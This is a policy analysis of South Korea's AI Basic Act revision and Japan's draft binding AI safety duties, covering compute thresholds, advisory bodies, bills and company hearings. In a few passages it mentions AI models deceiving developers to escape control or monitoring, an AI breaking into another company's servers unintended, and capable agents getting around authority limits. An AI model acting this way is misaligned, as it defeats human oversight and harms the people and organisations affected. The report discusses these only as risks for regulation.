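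California's law, which BSA cited in support of a clearer definition, also covers some incidents in which nobody gets hurt. Developers must report when a model deceives them to escape their control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Korean draft does not clearly cover such a case, and BSA's narrower definition would exclude it. For researchers who worry about losing control of AI, such a near miss may be the most useful thing a company could report, because it warns the government while there is still time to act.

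A safety expert could have asked the ministry to copy California's wording. That request would have been specific enough for anyone to check whether the final notice followed it.

### Does any model qualify?

On 20 January 2026, officials told reporters they believed no AI model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions for the safety duties, The Korea Herald reported. Published estimates seem to contradict this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large training runs, had estimated that the American company xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, released in February 2025.

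The two claims can both be true. The officials said that no model met all the conditions, so Grok-3 could have passed the 10^26 computation threshold and failed one of the other two tests. The ministry also may not have accepted Epoch AI's figure, since it is an estimate and developers often keep the real number private.

The test for advanced technology might exclude Grok-3, because xAI had released newer models by January 2026, but it could not exclude every model, since some are always the most advanced. If any of those had used more than 10^26 operations, the ministry could exclude it only by deciding that it did not risk a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or rights.

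The risk condition is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap, although The Korea Herald's report does not include the ministry's reasoning or a list of the models it considered. The condition is also circular, because Article 32 requires a developer to identify its model's risks only if the model already appears to pose a serious one. A developer that has not looked hard for dangers can more easily claim that the duty does not apply. The EU avoids much of this problem by presuming that the largest models are risky and leaving developers to argue otherwise.

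It is unclear whether the ministry has applied the duties to any model since January. BSA's August submission does not name one, though a real case would have helped explain its complaints, which is weak evidence that there had been none by then. The ministry had also not finalised its rules for counting operations, so a company close to 10^26 could not be sure which side it was on, though one that had used several times that amount could be.

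### Is training computation a good test?

Training computation is useful to regulators mainly because they can know it early. A developer has to arrange tens of thousands of chips before a training run of this size, so it can tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold and can look for dangers before it releases the model. Larger training runs have also tended to produce models with a wider range of abilities, including some that their developers did not plan. Regulators can check the amount of computation more easily than a company's opinion of its own risks.

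The cost of a large training run also keeps most small companies below the threshold. BSA argued that a threshold the government might keep changing would make planning harder, especially for small and medium-sized firms, but few of those firms could pay to run 30,000 chips for three months. CCIA opposed the threshold but conceded that the duties were "not onerous" and resembled what companies already did voluntarily. If so, regulating a harmless model by mistake would burden its developer far less than missing a dangerous one could harm the public.

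The main weakness of the test is that it measures how much computation goes into a model, not how dangerous the model is. ITIF argued that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of computation, so a threshold that suits language models might miss powerful systems that analyse images. Developers can also make a model much more capable with a little extra training. As chips and training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date.

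CCIA cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model it considered as capable as models above the Korean threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters, or internal settings, for each token, a small piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 3 per cent of the Korean threshold and a third of the EU's. If CCIA was right about the model's abilities, lowering the Korean threshold to the EU's level would still have left out a model as capable as those already above it.

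CCIA also argued that the threshold would mostly affect American companies and spare their Korean and Chinese competitors, which could violate South Korea's trade commitments. This objection is weaker, because the rule applies to any company that trains a large enough model, wherever the company is based. CCIA's own alternative, a test of what models can do, would also mainly affect American companies if they built the most capable models.

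The critics disagreed about what should replace the threshold. ITIF wanted the AI safety institute to test systems after release, where people use them. Such testing could reveal that a medical tool works badly for some patients, which a laboratory test might miss. But it could come too late for a model that helps someone build a weapon, especially if the developer has published the model and can't take it back.

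Testing a model's abilities before release would deal with that problem and catch efficient models like DeepSeek-V3. But it is hard to decide which models to test, because nobody can know what a model can do until someone has examined it. A lower computation threshold could determine which models are tested, and further duties could apply only to those found to be dangerous. South Korea instead chose a high threshold and added a risk condition, so the duties bind only models that meet both. BSA, which belongs to the ministry's study group on revising the Act, expects the group to examine whether the computation threshold is still appropriate.

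## Who has a say in South Korea's revision of the law?

Three groups are working on changes to the AI Basic Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT has a study group of about 50 experts, and lawmakers are introducing their own bills. The National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential council that coordinates AI policy, sets the approach that ministries should follow. Companies and civic groups have places in the study group. None of the publicly named outsiders comes from an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

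### The study group

The ministry launched the study group on 25 March 2026, two months after the Act took effect. While writing the enforcement decree, the ministry had received comments it could not act on without changing the statute or winning wider agreement. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that it wanted the group to work through these comments during the grace period on fines. The commenters, among whom trade bodies had been especially active, therefore supplied much of the group's starting agenda.

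AI academic societies, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee nominated the group's members, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun, a daily newspaper. The group had more than 40 members at first and about 50 by September. It has three divisions, for scholarship and law, industry, and civil society, and each planned to meet two or three times a month. The division heads and other experts then reconcile the results in a plenary.

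This structure gives digital-rights groups a formal hearing, which some activists said the ministry had denied them when it drafted the original rules. But activists and companies mostly hold separate discussions before they meet. A researcher worried about humans losing control of AI doesn't clearly belong in any division. She could join the scholars through an academic society, but she would then have to persuade colleagues with other priorities before the plenary considered her case.

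Scholars do not necessarily want stricter rules either. In March 2025, 65 experts formed a separate group to propose amendments easing the Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. Choi Kyung-jin, president of the Korean AI Law Society, chaired its general subcommittee. He is the law professor who had told the Assembly that the law should contain only basic principles. It is unclear whether he or anyone else from that group joined the ministry's group.

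A search found no published list of the study group's members. BSA, the software industry body, has said it is a member, but without the other names it is impossible to tell whether any member works on catastrophic risk. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, said he would listen to a wide range of voices so that the Act could become a foundation for national AI competitiveness.

### The five changes on the table

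At the first meeting, the ministry gave five examples of changes that would require an amendment to the Act. ZDNet Korea listed them two days later:

- define "deployers", the businesses that put an existing AI model to use in a service
- require deepfake labels only for content that depicts people
- base the safety duties for large models on actual risk instead of training computation
- narrow the definition of high-impact AI and create a government-run register
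- make public bodies publish the results of impact assessments of their AI systems

People in the industry expected the discussion to stay close to these changes, though the ministry did not present them as a fixed agenda. Companies had long asked for several of the changes, including those on deepfakes and the scope of high-impact AI.

The deepfake rule currently covers realistic images of objects and scenery as well as people, so a company may have to label an image of an imaginary landscape. The proposed change would spare companies from labeling such images, but it would not meaningfully affect catastrophic risk.

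The proposal would change the definition of high-impact AI from AI "used" in a listed field to AI "intended" for use there. If a hospital sorted patients with a general chatbot sold for writing letters, the present wording could cover the chatbot, but the new wording might not, because the developer never meant it for medical decisions. The register would add some oversight by giving the government a record of high-impact systems, though it is unclear who asked for the register.

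Industry and civil society both have reasons to want the law to define deployers. CCIA, the American technology trade association, had asked for separate duties for developers and for the firms that build AI into their services, because the Act's broad term for an AI business left companies unsure of their obligations. Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, wants the law to cover hospitals and employers that use AI. She told the health equity journal *한국건강형평연구* (2026) that exempting them was the Act's biggest problem. A new definition could reduce developers' duties, create duties for hospitals, or both. Some critics fear that copying the European Union's definition would extend the law to people who only use a service.

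The ministry's proposal to publish impact assessments comes closest to what digital-rights groups want. Chang argued that the people a system affects should take part in assessing it, and that the National Human Rights Commission should be involved because the ministry sees AI from industry's point of view. The proposal would only let those people read the results, and only for public bodies' systems, so a private employer could still keep its assessment secret.

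### Replacing computation with "actual risk"

The proposed change to the safety duties matters most for catastrophic risk. BSA, CCIA and the think tank ITIF had all asked the ministry to stop using training computation as a test. ITIF argued that such thresholds add paperwork without making companies more accountable. These requests were specific and reached the ministry before it wrote its list, so the three organisations may well have influenced the agenda, though the law has not yet changed.

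The ministry also had its own reason to reconsider. It had said that no Korean company was in practice subject to the duties with the threshold at 10^26 operations. ZDNet Korea described a growing consensus that the test needed a redesign to have any effect. The ministry could lower the threshold by amending the decree, but only the Assembly could remove computation from the test, because the statute itself refers to it.

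"Actual risk" could lead to a stronger rule or a weaker one. Under a stronger rule, developers or the state's AI safety institute would test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack on a power grid. The duties would then apply to any model with such abilities, however little computation its developer had used.

A weak version would let the developer decide whether its model was dangerous, or let the government act only after an accident. Under the current rules, the duties already apply only if there is a serious risk, so deleting the computation test and changing nothing else would remove the only condition that an outsider can estimate. The effect depends on who judges the risk, when, and with what evidence, and the ministry's example did not settle any of these points.

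Independent safety researchers could be particularly useful here because they study how to test for dangerous abilities. They could propose a list of abilities and a way to measure each one, which would be specific enough to compare with the final text. No published account of the group's work mentions such a proposal.

### The drafting team

In September 2026 the ministry began turning the discussion into legal text. A new drafting team is reviewing the law clause by clause, and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, does the practical work. ZDNet Korea reported that the team includes study group members at division-head level and experts who examine the wording. Participants explain their positions in person because the organisers thought written minutes would not fully convey what the divisions had meant.

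A place on the drafting team is therefore probably worth more than an ordinary seat in the study group. An expert outside the team would need one of the division heads to understand her proposal and defend it when the team discussed the wording. The team is also considering AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and physical AI, such as robots. Agents are relevant to loss of control because they act without a person approving each step, but the team could treat them mainly as a problem of consumer protection or liability.

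An NIA official said the agency was considering drafting two or more versions of any clause on which the divisions sharply disagree. For the safety duties, one version might keep the computation threshold and another might replace it with tests of what a model can do. Drafting both would stop officials from presenting a compromise that nobody had accepted. If the ministry published the alternatives, readers could also see which demands were accepted.

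But someone would still have to choose between them, and that choice would move from the study group, where civil society has its own division, to the ministry, the National AI Strategy Committee and lawmakers. Companies and civic groups could both lobby all three privately at that stage, though civic groups have fewer staff.

### The bills in the National Assembly

Lawmakers can propose amendments to the Act without waiting for the ministry. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). By 7 August the Assembly had referred seven to its science and communications committee and published the other two for public notice.

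On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers proposed the bill that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argued that high-performance models had made new threats real, and that the Act had no separate system for managing high-risk models or responding to the cyber threats they pose. Their argument leaves out Article 32, but officials said in January that the article did not yet apply to any model.

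State designation could remove the circularity in Article 32, because the government would not have to wait for a developer to admit that its model was dangerous. To use the power well, officials would need reliable tests and information from developers, many of them abroad. The bill's value would also depend on whether officials could delay a release or only ask for better safeguards.

Kim Sung-won had also sponsored one of the 2024 bills containing the phrase "allow first, regulate later". A lawmaker can favour both light rules for most AI and state control of a few dangerous models, so his new bill is weak evidence that he has come to favour AI regulation in general.

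Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues introduced a bill on AI agents on 25 June. The bill would require businesses to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and to manage the risks of security failures and malfunctions when the agent connects to outside systems. A travel company might let its agent read a customer's calendar and book a train but not transfer money. Such limits would reduce the damage a misbehaving agent could do, but the company would choose them, and a very capable agent might find a way around them.

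A third security bill, from Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party, would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI and to control which systems it can reach. 안 also describes five bills about more familiar disputes:

- Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) would exempt minor edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty.
- Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party) would make developers add machine-readable labels and service companies add visible ones.
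- Lee Hoon-ki (Democratic Party) would state in law that companies may train AI on data that is not personal.
- Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive Party) would count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.
- Another bill would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups that AI policy must protect.

It is not clear who advised the sponsors. 안's account of their reasons names no outside expert, and a search found no record of a safety researcher briefing Kim Sung-won or Kim Hyun. Kim Sung-won's bill may have been timed in response to the news, without any adviser's involvement. The software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found had alarmed the security industry. On 31 August, iNews24 (2026) quoted Ha Jung-woo, the National AI Strategy Committee's full-time vice-chair, as saying that AI's direct link to security had become more important since Mythos. Lawmakers may have drawn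 the same conclusion from newspapers, security firms or the intelligence service.

One public event is better documented. On 31 March the Assembly AI Forum, a research group of lawmakers, held a session on amending the Act. The main speaker, Park Hyung-bin of Seoul National University of Education, talked about protecting teenagers and described American suicide cases involving chatbots. Choi Woo-seok, who heads the science ministry's division for AI safety and trust, asked whether new duties belonged in the AI Basic Act or in laws on education and medicine, and warned that rules are hard to remove once made. ZDNet Korea's report on the session doesn't mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control.

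### The National AI Strategy Committee

The ministry plans to take the study group's proposals to the National AI Strategy Committee before changing the law. A presidential decree gave the committee its present form in September 2025. According to Shin & Kim, the decree raised its membership from 45 to 50, made its civilian vice-chair full-time and tasked it with coordinating ministries and checking their progress. More ministers joined, including those for defence, health and labour.

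The committee's outside experts include Sangchul Park, the law professor who has argued against copying the European Union's law, and Shin Jin-woo, who chairs the division for technology and infrastructure. The committee also has a division for "AI democracy", with members from politics, public administration and civil society. A reporter complained in a ZDNet Korea column that none of these members was an AI expert, and argued that the division could not judge biased algorithms or unworkable rules without one. The committee replied that the division exchanged views with others and received proposals from technical experts. A search for this report found no outside member whose main subject is catastrophic risk.

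Bae Kyung-hoon, one of the committee's vice-chairs, has argued the companies' case for light rules. In 2024, as director of LG AI Research, he asked the Assembly for a minimal set of standards. He is now in charge of the revision as science minister and a deputy prime minister, and his ministry runs the study group. His earlier position does not determine what he will propose.

Outsiders have also tried to influence the committee in writing. It disclosed a draft national action plan in December 2025, and 17 civic groups sent comments in January. They said the draft promoted the development and use of AI but dealt poorly with its risks, companies' accountability and individual rights, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026). By then, the committee's divisions and task forces had held about 100 meetings on the draft in three months, and most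 of the work was over. The action plan of February 2026 still presents AI as a key means of growth and a better quality of life, and none of its 12 strategic fields has safety in its name.

### Amending existing laws first

On 6 November 2026 the committee adopted a framework for AI legislation. Under this framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The main exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. The committee wants separate legislation for those areas. It also allowed for new laws where speed matters to industry, as with AI data centres.

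The committee wanted to bring order to a flood of bills. Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. OhmyNews (2026), in *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*, reported that the committee sorted 274 of them by purpose:

| Purpose | Bills |
|---|---|
| Preventing misuse of AI | 102 |
| Spreading AI through industry and government | 90 |
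| Developing AI | 67 |
| Ensuring safety and trust | 15 |

Bills on safety and trust made up about 5 per cent of the total. Some of the bills on misuse may also concern severe harms, so the figure is only a rough measure of lawmakers' interest in catastrophic risk.

The framework makes ministries less likely to propose a separate law on the most capable models. People who want rules for these models will probably have to get them into the AI Basic Act, which makes the study group more important to them. Kim Sung-won's bill fits this approach because it amends the Act. But officials could argue that rules for models that threaten national security belong in the planned security legislation, where the public might see less of the debate. The framework guides ministries, and lawmakers can still introduce any bill.

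The framework puts clearer rules for companies ahead of additional duties. It allows quick legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with. As with the Japanese panels' approach, waiting for a confirmed danger could mean acting too late on a model that helps someone make a weapon. The committee could avoid this by accepting test results as confirmation, but it has not said whether it would.

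### The task force on superintelligence

At the same meeting, the committee created seven task forces, including one on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That task force reports directly to Ha and must identify ten measures by June 2027 to strengthen the national action plan for an age of superintelligence. The measures will be added to a policy plan, so they will not by themselves place duties on companies.

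The task force's purpose, preparing for superintelligence, is also broad enough to include both studying how people might lose control of such a system and building a Korean one. Ha told reporters in September that the years to 2030 were a "golden time" for AI competition and that government and companies should work as one team (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*). At the November meeting, however, Finance Minister Lee Hyung-il asked for more policy work on AI safety and on AI's effects on financial markets and inequality.

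The committee planned to choose each task force's members during November and start work at the end of the month. A search found no list of members for the superintelligence task force. A related task force, on surviving and recovering from cyberattacks, was already under way on 12 November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches task force against AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Lee Won-tae, a professor at Kookmin University, heads it, and that private-sector members of the committee would work with officials and the National Intelligence Service. If the superintelligence task force follows this model, it will include outsiders, but they could come from companies as easily as from safety research.

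### Where the amendments stand

A search found no draft amendment from the study group that the ministry had published by late November 2026. The ministry had aimed to have each division's proposals ready in June, merge them in the third quarter and make the changes in the fourth. The committee's meeting on 6 November dealt with the legislative framework, the task forces and data sharing. Neither news account of the meeting mentions the study group's proposals. The search also found no report of a vote on any of the nine bills.

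The ministry was still hearing new ideas on 25 November, when Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, argued at a strategy meeting that reviewing products before release is not enough for AI that acts on its own. OhmyNews reported that she proposed requiring AI providers to take out liability insurance to compensate people harmed in accidents. She also proposed graded licences that would let individual researchers work within set limits without seeking approval for each experiment. Bae promised to try to reflect the discussion in policy. Yoon's proposals are specific enough that readers can check whether a later draft includes them, but the drafting team had already been at work for nearly three months when she made them.

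The superintelligence task force will report too late to help with this revision unless the ministry misses its target by about six months. The grace period on fines could end before then, in January 2027. If the ministry had neither extended it nor got an amendment through the Assembly by that time, it would have to enforce the current law.

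## Why is Japan now drafting binding duties, and who was consulted?

On 27 November 2026 Japan's government presented the outline of a bill that would put binding safety duties on companies offering the most capable AI services. A group of seven experts had started discussing the change 30 days earlier. They heard from six companies, and no published account of their meetings lists a safety researcher or a civic group as a witness. The government argued that very capable AI could now do harm on a scale that existing law did not cover, and that officials had no way to make companies answer questions about it.

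### From the first Basic Plan to a call for penalties

Until 2026 the government relied on voluntary cooperation under the AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under the Act in December 2025. The plan directs the government's own work, so it could not give companies new duties. In the draft plan, the government promised to double the staff of J-AISI, the state's AI safety institute.

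In April 2026, the ruling LDP's subcommittee on AI proposed a stronger measure. It wanted the government to consider penalties for companies that refuse to report to the government when asked. Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토* (2026) describes the proposal, citing a report in the Yomiuri newspaper.

According to the Yomiuri, the case for penalties rested on deepfakes and copyright. Foreign AI services were producing images and videos resembling Japanese anime and manga characters. The government could ask providers what data they had trained on and how they prevented such copies, but providers did not have to answer. The party noted that the European Union penalises companies that refuse to give information, and feared that Japan would find it harder than other governments to get answers. The same proposal called for home-grown AI for self-driving cars, stronger domestic development of robot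 parts and chips, and special zones for robots.

The government then revised the Basic Plan. It published a draft on 19 June, took comments until 23 June, and obtained cabinet approval three weeks later, on 14 July. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi linked the revised plan to national strength, and the government warned of the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, according to *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) from 日本時事新聞, an online news outlet that links to the government papers it describes. The revised plan provides for benchmarks to track progress, and the government intends to update the plan every year. Officials did not name who sent the comments, so it is hard to credit anyone outside government with a change to the plan.

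### The decision to reopen the law

The formal review of the Act began in the autumn, as part of a drive to spread AI faster. On 1 October Takaichi told the government's growth strategy council that using high-performance AI was essential to Japan's growth. She asked her ministers to produce a concrete picture of a society that runs on trustworthy AI, principles for regulatory reform, and an action plan by the end of the year.

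The Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy took up the first of these on 26 October. Its staff presented survey figures from 2025 showing that 8.9 per cent of workers in health and social care had employers who were using or trying out generative AI, against 46.8 per cent in information and communications. They also set out plans for three working groups: one to choose indicators for the Basic Plan, one to study work and education, and one to review the law.

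The staff's reason for the legal review was a growing fear that high-performance AI could gravely endanger people's lives, through misuse or unexpected behaviour. The LDP had given different reasons in April. Officials kept the party's idea of penalising companies that refuse to report, but now tied it to much larger dangers. The official papers do not establish whether incidents or experts caused that shift.

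Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office who is overseeing the work, told the legal review group on 28 October that the government would re-examine the whole legal framework for AI. He thought it was no longer enough to simply choose between tighter and looser regulation. Takaichi repeated the commitment abroad on 9 November, at an AI security conference organised by the French government.

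### Who sits on the legal review group

The group's seven members are:

- Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, who chairs it
- Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University
- Naoaki Okazaki, a computer scientist at the Institute of Science Tokyo
- Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura, lawyers at two large commercial firms
- Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA
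- Miho Naganuma, who represents Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and works for the electronics company NEC

Four of them had helped to prepare the 2025 law. The AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 minutes of February 2025 list Jun Okada as a member of the AI Strategy Council, and Ikegai, Tonomura and Naganuma as members of the study group beneath it. All four attended the meeting that approved a report favouring existing laws and voluntary measures. A change in membership therefore can't fully explain why the government's advisers were now designing binding rules.

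Unlike the earlier study group, the new group has no consumer representative and nobody from J-AISI. Okazaki can explain to the lawyers how language models work, but no member comes from an organisation that specialises in the dangers of advanced AI.

The Cabinet Office minutes of the parent panel's first meeting, in September 2025, list 16 members. Seven worked for companies, and none worked for a consumer body or an independent safety organisation. The members include Akiko Murakami of J-AISI and Yuko Harayama, who both served on the study group, and Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, which was later one of the six companies at the hearing.

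Two panel members submitted papers on 26 October. Judging by 日本時事新聞's summary, neither paper dealt mainly with catastrophic risk. Yosuke Okada listed seven things a business needs to use AI safely for important work, including guardrails, backup systems and constant monitoring. He recommended managing data, operation and monitoring on one platform, though he heads an AI company and so has a commercial interest in that recommendation. Murakami wanted the body that coordinates ministries to have real authority, and asked that any conversion of laws into computer code leave room for interpretations that protect people.

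### Where the members disagreed

The minutes of the group's first meeting, on 28 October, record opinions without naming the speakers. 日本時事新聞 reported a range of views on how far the law should go.

Some remarks were in favour of stronger powers. One was that Article 16, under which the government gathers information and gives advice, had worked in some cases and failed in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another was that members needed to consider whether the government could demand a report when harm was only likely, since the article assumes that someone's rights have already been infringed. The group also heard that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves model development and experimentation unregulated.

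There were also calls for restraint. Privacy law and industry rules already cover many problems, and one speaker said that an AI law should not address every risk. Companies unsure whether a rule applied to them might hold back from useful work. Another concern was that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden Japanese companies but not their foreign competitors.

The members also discussed how severe the rules should be, and someone raised the possibility of emergency orders, and of penalties that apply directly to a violation, in cases involving public safety. Within three weeks, the group had rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI in its outline. Accounts of the outline don't mention emergency orders.

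Two technical problems from that meeting still matter. Officials had compared the computation thresholds used by the EU, California and some other American states. A member replied that the computation needed would fall over time, so the law should also classify models by measuring what they can do. The other problem was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If nobody knows who developed such a model, the government has no one to give an order to.

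### The hearing of 11 November

The group held its second meeting in private, according to SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진* (2026), which cited the Mainichi newspaper. Officials had invited three Japanese companies (the telecoms group NTT and the AI developers Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three with foreign parents (Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan). They asked each company how it viewed the risks of AI, including cyberattacks and terrorism, what it did about them, and what binding or voluntary rules it thought necessary.

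All six companies build or sell AI, so the bill could affect any of them. The witness list included no independent researcher who could have challenged the companies' answers on questions such as how much delay a safety test is worth.

The Cabinet Office published papers from four of the companies and withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. 日本時事新聞 described three of the published ones:

| Company | What it asked for |
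|---|---|
| Anthropic Japan | Clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models; incident reports and a risk report every six months; one evaluation and one report that several countries would accept |
| Google | No rigid rules and no duties before a company offers its AI; incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan; the same safety standards for companies of any size or origin |
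| SB Intuitions | Reports only as far as their purpose requires; protection for trade secrets; rules that work equally for providers outside Japan |

Anthropic came closest to the position of people worried about catastrophic risk, because it said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. But the company did not persuade the group to consider binding duties, because officials had already included them before the hearing in a draft they presented at the same meeting.

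The companies may have had more influence on the conditions attached to the duties. One week later, the group's outline called for consistency with foreign rules, care with trade secrets and no duplication of reports under other laws. Anthropic, SB Intuitions and Google had each asked for one of these through an official channel. Officials could have planned all three beforehand, since they are common requests when governments regulate technology. SB Intuitions also wanted the law to apply to foreign providers, but members had already asked for that in October.

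The outline's five legal items did not include the six-monthly risk reports that Anthropic had requested. The group also wanted the government to collect information when serious harm was likely, which goes further than the incident reports Google preferred.

### Did anyone else get a hearing?

The group held its third meeting on 18 November by circulating papers, so no witness could have spoken. Its next documented step was the draft of 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) attributes the draft to the government's AI strategy panel and includes a photograph of Shiozaki addressing a working group under the panel that day, presumably the legal review group. The article mentions no witnesses, but it is too short to rule them out.

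A search found no record of a safety researcher, consumer group or other civic body giving evidence at any of these meetings. They may have spoken to members or officials in private, but the published papers would not show it, because even the members' remarks are anonymous.

### How the proposal developed

Officials began on 11 November by sorting cases by whether the system exceeds a certain level of performance and whether the risk belongs to a specified group. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system poses one of the specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else, including fraud committed with a powerful model and accidents involving a weak one.

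Officials also separated providers from users. Criminal law and industry rules already cover much of what a user might do wrong, but no comparable law covers the companies that offer AI as a service. They therefore gave priority to rules for providers.

The outline of 18 November listed three risks: cyberattacks, unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disorder in society, and terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The group wrote that concern about these risks had grown since the start of 2026. Its second reason for acting was that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16. It did not identify the companies or the investigations.

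The proposal became more detailed with each version:

| | 11 November | 18 November | 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | A duty for high-performance AI and specified risks | The same duty | Measures such as blocking answers that help with attacks |
| Reports | Providers report to the state | Reports after serious harm, and whenever the state asks | Reports also when there is a concrete risk of serious harm |
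| Penalties | For disobeying an order | For disobeying an order or failing to report | For disobeying an order or a request for a report |
| Foreign companies | Left for discussion | Covered if people in Japan use the service to a certain extent | Covered if the service has enough users in Japan |
| J-AISI | Role left for discussion | A larger role | May carry out technical investigations |

Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) gives the fullest account of the last version. It is second-hand, drawing on reports by Startup Fortune, The Japan Times and others, but it agrees with Jiji and two other summaries on the main duties.

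Neither the group nor the government presented the bill as a break with the policy of promoting AI. In its 18 November outline, the group said it would be inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the aim of making Japan more competitive. The voluntary system would remain the general rule.

### What a provider would have to do

A provider under the new rules would have to stop its AI from answering questions that help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. It would also have to prevent the AI from overstepping its limits. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a summary of a Kyodo news agency report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the example of an AI breaking into another company's servers when nobody intended it to. This second duty brings the proposal closer to concerns about losing control of AI, because the danger comes from the system's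 own behaviour and there may be no criminal user to prosecute.

The Seoul Economic Daily, cited by Infobae, reported a further duty to check the identity or attributes of people who use AI that is highly capable of cyberattacks. Such checks could let a security company use a powerful model to look for flaws in its own network while denying anonymous customers access. They would not address the risk of a model misbehaving on its own.

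The government would put the technical details in guidelines, so that officials could change them as models improve. This is a reasonable way to regulate a fast-moving technology, but the most important text for safety experts may be a guideline that nobody has written yet. Depending on that guideline, a duty to block dangerous answers could mean a simple filter or months of testing by specialists.

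Providers would also have to notify the government when they detect serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The deadline is still undecided, but the drafters cited the 15 days that California usually allows and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois laws due to apply next year. *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, from Vietnam's state radio VOV, adds that reportable incidents would include an AI system malfunctioning or departing from its intended behaviour.

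The reference to a concrete risk could cover near misses, such as an AI agent that gets into a hospital's network and leaves before damaging anything. It is less clear whether a company would have to report a model that deceived its testers but never left the laboratory. A safety expert could ask for a sentence clarifying this.

### Recommendations, orders and penalties

The group chose what it called "indirect" penalties. If a chatbot gave a user workable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, the government would first ask the provider for a report and recommend a better safeguard. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a good reason, the government could order it to act. The penalty would be for disobeying the order or refusing to report, not for the original failure.

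The 18 November outline was less clear about this sequence. One passage set penalties for ignoring a recommendation, while the list of legal items set them for breaching an order. The 27 November version requires an order before any penalty.

Shiozaki has emphasised information more than punishment. VOV quoted him as saying that the provisions would ensure the state can gather the information it needs about AI when necessary or in an emergency. This is valuable for catastrophic risk, since officials can't respond to a danger that a company keeps to itself. But a provider that neglects its safeguards would face no penalty until the government noticed and the provider then refused to improve.

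The size of the penalty is undecided. The Nikkei newspaper gave a maximum of 100 million yen, or about 627,000 US dollars, but the official draft contains no figure and refers to Japan's other digital laws as a guide. A fine of 100 million yen would be about 30 times the South Korean maximum, but less than the 1 million dollars California can impose and far less than the EU's limit of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros for developers of general-purpose models.

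Inspections are also uncertain. The Nikkei had reported that officials might enter the premises of companies with weak safeguards. In the 27 November draft, the government proposed only to consider whether it needed this power and, if so, to limit it and protect trade secrets. Without inspections, officials would depend largely on what companies chose to tell them and on tests that J-AISI could run from outside.

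### Which models and companies the bill would cover

The duties would apply only to services that are capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. Officials may use training computation to measure capability, but they have not set a threshold for computation or for the number of users. They are considering exempting services whose design keeps the risk low, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

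The second test is how the bill would apply to foreign companies. The group wrote that an overseas service should "naturally" fall under the rules if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. The draft doesn't list companies, but Jiji thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and the Seoul Economic Daily also mentioned Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Counting users makes it easier for a company to know whether it has duties, but poorly measures catastrophic risk. One person asking a model for help with a nerve agent is more dangerous than a thousand people asking it for recipes. A very capable model with a few hundred Japanese customers might fall outside the rules, depending on where officials set the user threshold.

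In October, members noted that no rules cover development and experiments. The later drafts apply to companies that provide services, and the published summaries don't clearly extend the duties to models that have no customers yet. A developer may run a new model internally for months before selling access to it, and researchers who worry about loss of control see danger in that period too.

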